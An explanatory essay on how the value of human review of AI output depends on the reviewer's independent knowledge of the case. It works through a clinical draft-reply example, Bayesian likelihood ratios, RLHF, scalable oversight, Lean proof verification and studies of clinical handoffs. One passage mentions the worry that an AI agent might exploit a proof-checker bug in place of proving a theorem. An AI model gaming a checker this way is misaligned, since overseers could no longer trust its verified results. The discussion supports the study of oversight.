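# How human oversight of AI output depends on the reviewer's independent knowledge of the case

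## What a reviewer of AI work may or may not know

Human oversight of AI output means that people check what an AI system produces and correct or stop it where it is wrong. For example, a doctor approves a reply that software has drafted for a patient, an engineer reads a change to a program before it goes live, or a paid rater picks the better of two answers, which helps train the next model. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they see cause. Most of the work is what *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calls content judgment, which means deciding whether the output itself is good enough, for example whether a text has its facts right, a program is safe from attack or a contract would stand up in law.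 To decide that, a person has to compare the output with other information, and how useful the check is depends heavily on whether any of that information came from a source other than the AI.

### One draft, four reviewers

A patient in her seventies takes a tablet for high blood pressure. Last month she told her doctor by phone that she felt dizzy when she stood up. The doctor told her to stop the tablet and come in for a blood-pressure check in six weeks, but forgot to record this in her chart. The pharmacy, still working from the old prescription, has sent another box, and the patient writes to the clinic to ask whether she should be taking the tablets. She does not mention the call because she assumes the clinic knows about it. An AI system with access to her message and her chart drafts a reply telling her to take one tablet every morning, as before. This advice is wrong, although the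 draft is clear and polite and the dose is a normal one.

Charts do go out of date like this. In *CancelRx Case Study*, a medical assistant says that a drug the patient has stopped taking "just sits there" on the list, visit after visit, because the provider never removes it.

Suppose a doctor has to approve the draft before it goes out, and four doctors with the same training could do it. The first sees only the draft. She can tell that the drug exists, that doctors prescribe it for high blood pressure and that the dose is ordinary. She would have stopped a draft with a dose of "ten tablets every morning", but she has no reason to object to this one.

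A colleague checks the draft against the chart. This would catch some errors, such as a dose the AI had miscopied. But the chart also lists the tablet as current, so he approves the draft with more confidence than the doctor who saw only the draft, though he has no better grounds for believing that the tablet is current.

Another doctor can also open the chart, and she has looked after the patient for years. She knows that the patient lives alone, fell last winter and has had trouble with tablets before. None of this contradicts the draft, but it may make her uneasy enough to ring the patient, and one question would then settle the matter. She may also decide not to ring, because she remembers the patient taking this tablet for a decade. That memory predates the earlier telephone call and supports the draft, just as the chart does.

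That leaves the doctor who made the call, who will know the draft is wrong if she reads the line about the tablet and remembers the conversation.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions that an overseer must meet: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation (the paper's term is "epistemic access"), control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. All four doctors can block the draft, are awake, and wish the patient well. They differ only in their epistemic access, specifically in what they know about her.

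Laws do not always account for this difference. California's AB 3030, as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), requires a clinic to add a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" it. Any of the four doctors could satisfy that wording. The European Union's AI Act requires more. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. But all of this is knowledge about the system, and the doctor with the chart could have it and still approve the draft.

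### Case knowledge, expertise and independence

The *case* is the particular thing a piece of output is about. Here it is one patient and her treatment; elsewhere it might be a family, a codebase or a single question. *Case knowledge* consists of facts about that case, including the dizziness, the fall, the call and whatever the chart correctly records. *Domain expertise* is general knowledge and skill that applies to any case in the field, such as knowing what the drug does, what the usual dose is, and that drugs of this kind can make people dizzy. More expertise would not give the doctor with the chart the missing facts, because pharmacology does not include what two people said on the phone last month.

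The economist Friedrich Hayek drew much the same distinction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He contrasted scientific knowledge, the knowledge of general rules, with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and argued that practically everyone has some advantage over others in knowledge of particulars. He was arguing against central economic planning, but one of his reasons applies fairly well to AI: he thought such knowledge cannot enter into statistics, so a planner who works from statistics cannot take direct account of it. An AI system that works from charts is in a similar position when nobody wrote down a call.

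Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, formally model a related contrast. Their algorithm assesses everyone on the same fixed set of facts, while their human evaluator can choose what to find out about each person, as the patient's long-standing doctor does if she rings to ask about dizziness. They also show that a larger set of facts generally outweighs this freedom, which is a reason not to assume that the human is always better informed. In other research on human-AI teams, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the term "information asymmetry" for cases where people have additional contextual knowledge, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) names it and capability asymmetry as separate ideas.

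Case knowledge on its own is not enough to expose an error. The doctor with the chart knows the case well but lacks *independent information*, which is information that he did not get from the AI output and that does not share the output's errors. The chart did not come from the AI, but the AI took its mistake from the chart, so both contain the same error. A source can therefore be independent with respect to one error and not another. The chart can reveal a dose that the AI miscopied, but it can't reveal that its own entry is out of date. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a parameter for the overlap between the human's knowledge and the AI's, and this overlap is complete when the doctor relies on the chart to check whether the tablet is current. A simple probability model can express how much such overlap increases missed errors.

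"Independent" can also describe a reviewer's judgment, which is easy to confuse with independent knowledge of the case. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, exempts some clinical software from device regulation, and one test is whether a clinician can "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. The guidance recommends showing the clinician the required inputs, how the software works, and known gaps such as missing or corrupted data. Independent judgment is useful, but a doctor who reviewed the basis of the draft reply in this way would find the chart entry, see that the AI had applied it sensibly, and agree. A check for missing data might well find no problem either, since the chart has an entry for the tablet and the entry looks complete.

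*Ground truth* is the correct answer, or a record that people trust enough to score output against. The correct answer here is that the patient should not take the tablet. People would normally trust the chart, but a clinic that scored its AI drafts against its charts would mark this one as correct. The doctor who made the call has the ground truth. The doctor who has known the patient for years has only clues to it, but they may be enough, because a reviewer who knows enough to ask can stop a bad draft without knowing the right answer.

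### Errors in the output and errors in the reviewing

An *error of commission* is something false or harmful that the output contains, such as "one tablet every morning". An *error of omission* is something important that it leaves out. The draft, for example, does not mention the blood-pressure check that the doctor asked for.

Omissions are harder to review for. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) notes that a lawyer can check an invented citation against the legal record, but when an authority is missing, "nothing in the output points to what is absent". Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. That seems slightly too strong. The doctor who made the call would notice the missing check without redoing the work, because she asked for it herself. For the other three, Williams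 is close to right. Verifying the draft sentence by sentence doesn't help much either. *Flow-by-Flow* observes that a summary containing only statements from its source can still reverse the source's meaning by what it leaves out. For example, if the AI had written "your chart lists one tablet every morning", every word would have been accurate.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes people who follow an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite signs that contradict it. By that standard, the doctor who sees only the draft shows no automation bias when she approves it, because she had nothing to check it against. The doctor who made the call does show it if she glances at a fluent paragraph and clicks "approve". The doctor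 who knows the patient is harder to classify, since she could have got the evidence with one telephone call. A definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, would probably include her, because it treats automation bias as the use of automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". A warning about over-reliance may help a reviewer who is neglecting what she knows or could find out, but it gives no new facts to one who has only the draft.

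In research on automation bias, "commission" and "omission" describe the person's mistakes. Skitka and the FDA use "commission" for following wrong advice and "omission" for failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Williams uses the words for faults in the output, which suits the review of drafts better.

### Review in training, and review of work beyond the reviewer

Reviewers also shape AI systems before those systems reach a clinic. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that human evaluators prefer. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. An evaluator who had only the chart and preferred "one tablet every morning" to a reply that first asked the patient about recent changes would help train the model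 to skip the question. That evaluator is working under *partial observability*, which means seeing only part of what happened. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an output is acceptable, or which of two is better.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Bowman and colleagues' 2022 description of the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds the difficulty of supervising agents that act faster than a person can review. The methods include debates between AI systems before a human judge and, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes, dividing a hard evaluation into smaller problems that people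 can supervise. The case of the stopped tablet presents a different difficulty, because the doctor with the chart may be as skilled as the AI and have all afternoon to read.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The examples of the four doctors suggest that oversight depends on what the reviewer independently knows about the case. The strong version of this claim is that reviewers catch errors only if they have such knowledge. The weak version is that it makes them more likely to catch a definable class of errors. The table shows what each doctor could catch, whether or not they do in practice.

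| Error in the draft | Sees only the draft | Also has the chart | Also knows the patient | Made the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tablets every morning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A normal dose, miscopied from the chart | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice to take a tablet the doctor has stopped | No | No | If she asks | Yes |
| No mention of the blood-pressure check | No | No | If she asks | Yes |

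The example of the ten tablets counts against the strong form, read literally, because a doctor can catch that error by domain expertise alone. A defender could answer that capable systems seldom make such crude mistakes, and that nearly all their remaining errors are about the case. That may be true, but it is an empirical question. The evidence against it would be reviewers without independent case knowledge who regularly catch consequential errors in the output of real systems, whether by expertise or by noticing that one part of the output contradicts another. This evidence would have to include how often those reviewers raise false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects every draft also catches every error. The definition of case knowledge also has to stay fixed. If any fact that exposes an error is afterwards counted as case knowledge, no evidence could count against the strong form.

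The weak form requires specifying in advance which errors belong to the class. One way is to include an error, relative to a given body of material, when the same output could be correct for another case that looks identical in that material. For example, a second patient could have the same chart and the same message, but a doctor who never made any call. The draft would be correct for her, and the doctor with the chart would have no basis for approving one draft and rejecting the other. The stopped tablet and the missing blood-pressure check both belong to the class relative to the chart. The ten tablets do not, because that advice would not be sensible for any patient.

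Logically, a reviewer confined to the shared material cannot tell such cases apart, but whether reviewers who have the missing facts use them is a question for experiment. In the cleanest test, reviewers with equal training but different knowledge of the case would judge the same drafts, some correct and some with errors of this class. The weak form is wrong if those who know the case approve the faulty drafts as often as the strangers do, or if they reject more drafts of every kind and are no better at telling correct drafts from faulty ones. The weak form could also be true but matter little, because few harmful errors fall into the class or because a well-kept chart would give a stranger nearly everything the long-standing doctor knows. In that case, the clinic would do better to work on improving the chart than on choosing the reviewer.

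## How a reviewer's own information exposes an error

Reviewing a draft means estimating how likely it is to be wrong and acting on the estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, describes how an ideal reasoner would make that estimate. It also shows exactly when a piece of information adds nothing to a check.

### Bayes' rule for a reviewer

Call the draft D and the error it may contain E. The reviewer also has a signal S, which can be anything she brings besides the draft, such as a chart entry or a memory. Once she has read the draft, she gives the error a probability P(E | D), read as "the probability of E given D". Dividing this by the probability that the draft does not contain the error gives the odds. The signal then multiplies the odds:

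odds(E | D, S) = odds(E | D) × P(S | E, D) / P(S | not E, D)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how often this signal accompanies such drafts when they contain the error with how often it does when they do not.

Take the patient whose doctor stopped her blood-pressure tablet by phone and forgot to record it. If one draft in 20 of this kind recommends a drug that the doctor has stopped, the odds of this error are 1 to 19. The doctor who has known the patient for years remembers that she fell last winter. If such falls are four times as common among patients whose doctor has stopped the tablet as among those still taking it, the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, which is far from proof but a good reason to ring her. If she then says that her doctor told her to stop, and patients say this a hundred times as often when it is true as when it is not,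 the odds become 400 to 19, a probability of about 95%.

The doctor who checks the draft against the chart gets no such help. The chart would list the tablet as current whether or not the patient is still supposed to take it. Since the AI took its advice from that entry, anyone who has read the draft should expect to find the entry in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 19. Any signal that carries no information about the error beyond what the draft carries leaves an ideal reasoner's estimate unchanged, however official the source or however long she spends reading it.

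A likelihood ratio is specific to one signal and one error. A doctor who finds that the dose in the draft matches the chart has ruled out a miscopied dose, so he can be slightly more confident in the draft overall, but he should not change his odds that the draft is wrong about the stopped tablet.

### Errors that are already on the page

The formula assumes that the reviewer has drawn every possible conclusion from the draft before she considers the signal. Real readers do not do this, and they can fall far short when reading mathematical proofs. The text of a proof and the rules of logic determine whether each step follows, so an ideal reasoner would spot any gap on first reading.

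In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed a decade earlier. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he had not yet studied the 19 pages carefully, but that they looked "very approachable and clear". Paata Ivanishvili then found a flaw in Lemma 5.3, and Keller and Klein withdrew the proof. Ivanishvili needed time and expertise to find the flaw, but no outside facts beyond what a specialist knows.

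Expertise and time therefore help a reviewer who has only the draft, but at best they make her estimate as good as the one an ideal reader would form from the same draft.

### A thousand drafts

An example with invented numbers shows how much this limit can matter. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts and 50 of them are wrong. In 20 of those, a good enough reader could find the error from the text alone. The other 30 look fine to anyone who doesn't know the facts of the case. Suppose also that each reviewer catches 80% of the errors visible to her.

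A reader who has only the drafts catches 16 errors. A second such reader, working independently, would catch 80% of the four that the first missed, bringing the total to about 19. This is optimistic, since two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. More such readers would bring the total closer to 20 but never above it. The same limit applies to people whose ratings train a model, if they see only part of what it did.

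A reviewer who knows the facts of every case can detect any of the 50 errors, and she catches 80% of them, or 40. Suppose instead that she knows the cases only from the chart, and that 10 of the 30 hidden errors come from a wrong chart entry. She cannot detect those 10, so she catches 80% of the remaining 40, which is 32.

Reviewers also flag some correct drafts. If the reviewer flags 5% of the 950 correct drafts, she makes about 47 false flags along with her 40 correct ones. The table is based on the assumptions that every reviewer has this false-alarm rate and that, when there are two reviewers, either can flag a draft.

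| Reviewer | Errors within reach | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader with only the drafts | 20 | 16 | 47 |
| Two such readers | 20 | 19 | 93 |
| Knows the cases only from the chart | 40 | 32 | 47 |
| Knows the facts of the cases | 50 | 40 | 47 |

The second reader catches about three more errors and nearly doubles the false alarms. Better training would cost less and achieve the same result, since a single reader who caught 95% of the visible errors would find 19, as many as the two readers find together.

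These conclusions depend heavily on the split between 20 visible and 30 hidden errors. If 45 of the 50 errors were visible in the text, a reader with only the drafts would catch 36, and knowledge of the case would add only four. The example also assumes that people who have the relevant facts use them 80% of the time, which experiments would have to test.

### When the check and the draft share a source

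When the reviewer knows the cases only from the chart, she cannot see the 10 *shared-source errors*, in which the draft and the information used to check it are wrong for the same reason. These errors are worse than an ordinary gap in her knowledge because the check appears to succeed.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* has a medical example that can be used to quantify this. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if the doctor and the AI drew on different evidence. If the second flag just repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 6.5%, but someone who mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%. The paper calls this mistake *correlation neglect* and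 cites experimental evidence of it, including evidence from radiologists. A doctor makes the same mistake, this time toward reassurance, by treating the chart's agreement with the draft as a second opinion on whether the tablet is current.

Two judgments can also share errors even when neither was copied from the other. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Prompting the model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Forecasting is not the same as review, but the result is a reason to doubt that forming an opinion alone makes a reviewer's errors independent of the AI's.

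### Four ways to find an error

The easiest errors to find are contradictions within a draft. If a reply tells the patient to take one tablet every morning and later mentions her evening dose, a careful reader with no medical training can notice the conflict but can't tell which instruction is right. Domain expertise exposes errors that would be wrong whatever the details of the case, such as an instruction to take ten tablets every morning or a lemma that does not hold. Knowledge of the case exposes errors such as an instruction to take a tablet that this patient has stopped. The remaining way to find an error is to run a test, which produces information nobody had before. An engineer can run a program and see whether it crashes, even if she could not have predicted the crash from the code.

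For mathematics, the strongest such test is a proof checker. The best known is Lean, a language for writing theorems and their proofs in full formal detail. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. If the kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, acceptance has a likelihood ratio close to zero for the error "this proof is invalid", and the reviewer should have almost no doubt that the proof is valid.

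This happened with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Keller and Klein had tried to prove. It concerns polynomials of degree d whose many variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if the value has variance v, flipping some single variable must change it, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that if this is true, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, which the proof checker Lean accepted.

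In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote, "I haven't yet understood the proof", but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it. This is a counterexample to the strong claim that reviewers catch errors only if they have independent knowledge of the case. A check that needs no such knowledge can settle whether a long and difficult piece of AI output is valid. The experts also worked from the text and their general skill, not from independent knowledge of the case.

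The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a cleaner case because nobody had time to read it. Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, and said they looked forward to work explaining its ideas.

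A check must stop faulty proofs as well as accept correct ones. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a faulty proof drafted by ChatGPT. The proof relied on a certain map being an injection, meaning that it never sends two inputs to the same output, but the map was not an injection, and the authors had not noticed. They ran the argument through Aristotle, an automated prover that writes Lean, and got back a finished formal proof. They saw the gap in the draft only later, and had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to find out that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked.

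Proof checkers can have shared-source errors too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that they won't share the same bug. This precaution became more important in 2026, as AI models got very good at finding bugs and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being explicitly told to. But even separate checkers rely on the same logic, and a flaw in it would affect them all. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore also used two checkers that have been formally proved, assuming set theory, never to accept a false proof.

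### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a proof proves its formal statement, but someone still has to know whether that statement is the one they meant. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write formal proofs, gives an example from a benchmark of competition problems. The problem asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a certain kind of power series. The formal version has "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The series diverges at 1, and Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, so proving the formal statement would mean proving that 0 is irrational.

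The system proved 22 benchmark statements false, most of them because of mistakes in the formalization. So machines can find some of these mistakes without human help, at least when the mistake makes the statement false. This was less reliable earlier in the year. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that the AI missed in several rounds of its own checks. The agent kept proposing larger rewrites of the proof until a person constructed counterexamples and found that the statements were wrong. The paper recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

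A true statement that is not the intended one is harder to catch, because its proof is valid. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports valid proofs of formalized theorems that were weaker than the originals in the literature, for example because the formal version assumed something the original theorem was supposed to derive. The same problem appeared on a larger scale after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Around 45% of them came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog. The post, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), adds that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise,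 but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further could easily have been misled.

The weak claim is about errors like these, because the same formal statement can be exactly right for one mathematician and wrong for another who meant something different, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code alone which of them wrote it. Knowing what the person meant plays the same role here as knowing what the doctor said on the phone.

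Mathematicians can settle the meaning of a famous statement once and reuse it, whereas a clinic has no library of vetted statements about what each patient should be taking today. Experts had already vetted the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

### When a person improves on the machine

Catching errors does not always improve the final decisions. In the example of the thousand drafts, the reviewer who knows the cases flags 40 wrong drafts and about 47 correct ones. If she phones the patient about each flagged draft, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call. But if she replaces every flagged draft with the opposite advice, she corrects 40 and spoils about 47, and the clinic would have done better to send everything the AI wrote. With this many errors in the drafts, overruling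 them helps only if her false-alarm rate is below about 4.2%.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into a general condition. It compares a person's own yes-or-no judgment, the AI's, and a final decision that takes both into account. The paper defines *synergy* as the final decision being more accurate, over many cases, than either the person or the AI alone. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, it can differ from the AI's only when they disagree and it follows the person. Each of these overrides gains a correct answer over the AI alone if the person is right and loses one if the person is wrong. The pair therefore beats the AI exactly when the overrides are right more often than wrong, which the paper calls Human Correction. Synergy also requires the pair to beat the person, which by the same argument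 happens exactly when the decisions that follow the AI against the person are right more often than wrong. The paper calls this second condition Algorithmic Correction.

Campagner and colleagues then examined seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and decided again. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven sets, but synergy appeared in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues attribute this failure to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

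The paper's own counts suggest a somewhat different explanation. In the four sets without synergy, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 1,019 of 1,188 cases (86%). Clinicians who had been wrong when the AI was right also usually kept theirs, in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66%). They stood firm rather than giving in too readily, but they could not tell well enough when they should. Because the AI was right more often than they were, standing firm did more harm than good. A general warning against relying on AI might well have made their results worse.

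Reviewers need a way to tell when they should overrule a prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl described one in 1954, in what researchers now call "broken leg" cases. A formula may be very good at predicting whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it, because they have a specific fact that the formula lacks.

*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) modeled this kind of information asymmetry by giving a simulated human and a machine partly different sets of facts and varying how many they shared. As they shared more facts, combining their judgments on the same case helped less, while dividing the cases between them helped more. Review is a way of combining judgments, since the person and the AI both work on the same draft. The simulation used artificial data and simple linear models, so it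 shows only the direction of the effect.

Byun and Wilder ask when a person who is unsure how good an AI is can be certain of gaining from it. If she knew exactly how its predictions and her own related to the truth, any new information in the AI's predictions would help. If she doesn't know this, a modest assurance that the AI tracks the truth is enough, provided that its errors and hers are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance must be smaller than the AI's guaranteed covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of variance in her own predictions that is noise. The more errors they share, the better the AI must be, or the worse she must be, for her to be sure of gaining. Past a certain point, she is deferring to the AI more than combining its judgment with hers.

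*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures the AI's value to a person as the value of their combined information minus the value of what the person already knows. A reviewer's value can be measured the same way, as the value of what she and the AI know together minus the value of what the AI knows alone. A reviewer who knows a great deal may therefore add very little if the AI has already used all of that knowledge.

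The framework defines overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Under its assumptions, this share stays roughly constant as the AI gets better at using the same sources, but it can change when the AI gains access to new ones. If the clinic recorded its phone calls and gave the AI the transcripts, the doctor who made the call would lose most of her advantage on that draft, and the patient would probably get the right reply without her help.

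## What is lost when a patient changes hands, and what continuity preserves

At the end of every hospital shift, the doctor who is leaving has a few minutes to tell the next doctor what they need to know about the patients. A *handoff* (or handover) is the transfer of a case, with information and responsibility, from one person to another. Researchers have studied what happens to patients after handoffs and when they keep the same doctor for many years. If knowledge of the case matters as much as the example of the four doctors suggests, patients should do worse after a handoff than if they had kept the same doctor.

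### What a handoff carries

Suppose the woman with the blood-pressure tablet falls again and goes into hospital. By evening the day doctor knows that her blood pressure drops when she stands up, and that she says her own doctor stopped the tablet. Her heart rhythm is normal, so a heart problem probably did not cause the fall. A head scan shows no bleeding, but the day doctor is not fully reassured, because bleeding sometimes appears hours later.

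At night, the chart will still show the readings, the scan and the drug list. It is less likely to show the reason for withholding the tablet, the explanation that the doctor has ruled out, her doubt about the scan, or the signs that should make someone repeat it. She can act on all of these without writing them down, and the night doctor won't know to ask about her doubt. If he sees a tablet on the chart that nobody has given, he may well give it.

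I-PASS, a handoff protocol that pediatric hospitals developed for doctors in training, has a place for this kind of information. The letters stand for its five parts. The first, *illness severity*, is whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone who may get worse. The *patient summary* covers why she came in, what has happened since, what the doctors think is wrong and what they plan to do. The *action list* gives the tasks for the night, such as measuring her blood pressure standing up at ten o'clock. *Situation awareness and contingency planning* covers what might go wrong and how to respond, for example by repeating the scan if she becomes drowsy or confused. In the last part, *synthesis by receiver*, the night doctor repeats the main points in his own words and asks questions, so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding before leaving.

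Most of what would have been missing from the chart belongs in the summary or the contingency plan. But none of the five headings is specifically for explanations the doctor has rejected, so she could follow the protocol in a hurry and still not mention the heart rhythm.

### A structured handoff in nine hospitals

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested a program built around this mnemonic. Researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, before and after the program began. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm that better care would have avoided) fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions.

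The researchers also checked printed handoff documents and audio recordings for 14 key elements, nine written and five spoken. All 14 became more common, so doctors had been leaving out each of them at least some of the time. The fuller handoffs still took about two and a half minutes of talking per patient.

The weakness of this design is that it had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as usual, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed, such as another safety campaign or residents taking more care because they knew errors were being counted. The rate of adverse events that nobody could have prevented barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions, and it would probably have fallen more if the later patients had simply been healthier. But any general improvement in care would also reduce only preventable harm, so this comparison doesn't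 show that the handoff program was responsible. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, so the result does not depend on one unusual site.

Besides the mnemonic, the program also included communication training, observation of handoffs by senior doctors, and a campaign to maintain the new habits. A resident may prepare more thoroughly when a senior doctor is listening, whatever mnemonic she uses. The results fit the idea that missing information harms patients and that a better handoff restores some of it, but they do not show that the information itself was the cause.

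### Handovers in the middle of an operation

Anesthesiologists sometimes take over from one another during surgery. These handovers bear more closely on the question of case knowledge, because the replacement usually has much the same training as the person who leaves but has not spent the last few hours with the patient.

Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, studied 102,156 heart-surgery patients in Ontario. For 1,926 of them (1.9%), the first anesthesiologist left and a replacement finished the case. Of these patients, 6.9% died within 30 days, compared with 2.2% of the others.

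Patients who had a handover were already at higher risk. Their operations lasted five hours or more in 63% of cases, against 33% for the others, and 15% were emergencies, against 5%. Sun and colleagues therefore used the records to estimate how likely each patient was to have a handover, and gave more weight to patients who had one when it was unlikely or didn't have one when it was likely. For example, a handover in a short, planned operation counted heavily because the few patients who had one represented many similar patients. After weighting, the two groups were alike on nearly everything in the records. The 30-day death rates were then 4.2% with a handover and 2.2% without, with a hazard ratio of 1.89, meaning that patients died at a rate 89% higher after a handover (95% confidence interval 41% to 154%). Over one year, the rate was 66% higher.

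So the weighting removed more than half of the original gap. The remainder could be harm from handovers or come from unrecorded differences. For example, these data don't distinguish a six-hour operation that the surgeon expected to take six hours from one that should have taken four and went badly. The one that went badly is more likely to run past the end of someone's shift, and its patient is more likely to die.

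In the study, handovers were associated with more deaths only when the operation had started during regular working hours, which fits this suspicion. In Reuters Health's *Anesthesiology handover during cardiac surgery associated with increased mortality*, Randall Clark, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, said this was contrary to what most anesthesiologists would expect and raised residual confounding as a possible reason. Overruns could produce the pattern, because an operation that starts in the morning often reaches a shift change only because it has run long. Severe strokes, new dialysis and similar lasting harms were also hardly more common after handovers, which is odd given that deaths were much more common.

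On the other hand, the association with death within a year was stronger in complex operations, and the association with early death was stronger when the handover came during or after the patient's time on the heart-lung machine. This would be expected if lost information caused the harm, because a replacement has the most to catch up on in those situations. But they are also the situations in which the most can go wrong for other reasons.

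The association was much weaker in New York, where 8.5% of 103,102 heart-surgery patients had a handover and those patients had 16% higher odds of death. Edward Hannan, who led the New York study, told Reuters Health that it would be interesting to understand why handovers were both rarer and more dangerous in Ontario. One possible explanation is that where handovers are rare, they happen mostly in operations that have already gone wrong.

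Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, pooled 13 retrospective cohorts and one randomized trial, with more than a million patients in total. Using eight of the 14 studies, they report a 44% higher relative risk of a combined outcome of death and serious complications after a handover (95% confidence interval 23% to 69%). Results differed among the eight studies far more than chance would explain, scoring 97.6% on a measure of inconsistency that runs from 0 to 100%.

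More basically, the 44% does not seem to follow from the numbers that went into it. Zou and colleagues say they pooled adjusted estimates, which they list for each study. Six of the eight lie between 0.89 and 1.12, where 1 means no difference. Another study, with only 927 patients, found 1.44. For the last one, a large study from Ontario, they list separate figures for death, readmission and complications, the highest of which is 1.45. Even with that figure, the plain average of the eight is about 1.1, and no sensible weighting would raise it to 1.44. A difference of around 10% is a fairer summary of these studies, and some of that could still be due to confounding.

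### The randomized trial

The trial in the review is HandiCAP, which Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) report in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality*. Twelve German centers enrolled patients with serious illnesses before major surgery expected to last at least two hours. Researchers randomly assigned 908 patients to change anesthesiologists during the operation and 909 to keep the same one. The main outcome was death, readmission to hospital or a serious complication within 30 days.

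This happened to 30% of the patients in the handover group and 33% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.10, so the trial found no significant difference. Slightly fewer patients died in the handover group, 2.1% against 3.4%, but with only 49 deaths in total this difference could easily be chance. None of the 19 secondary outcomes differed significantly either.

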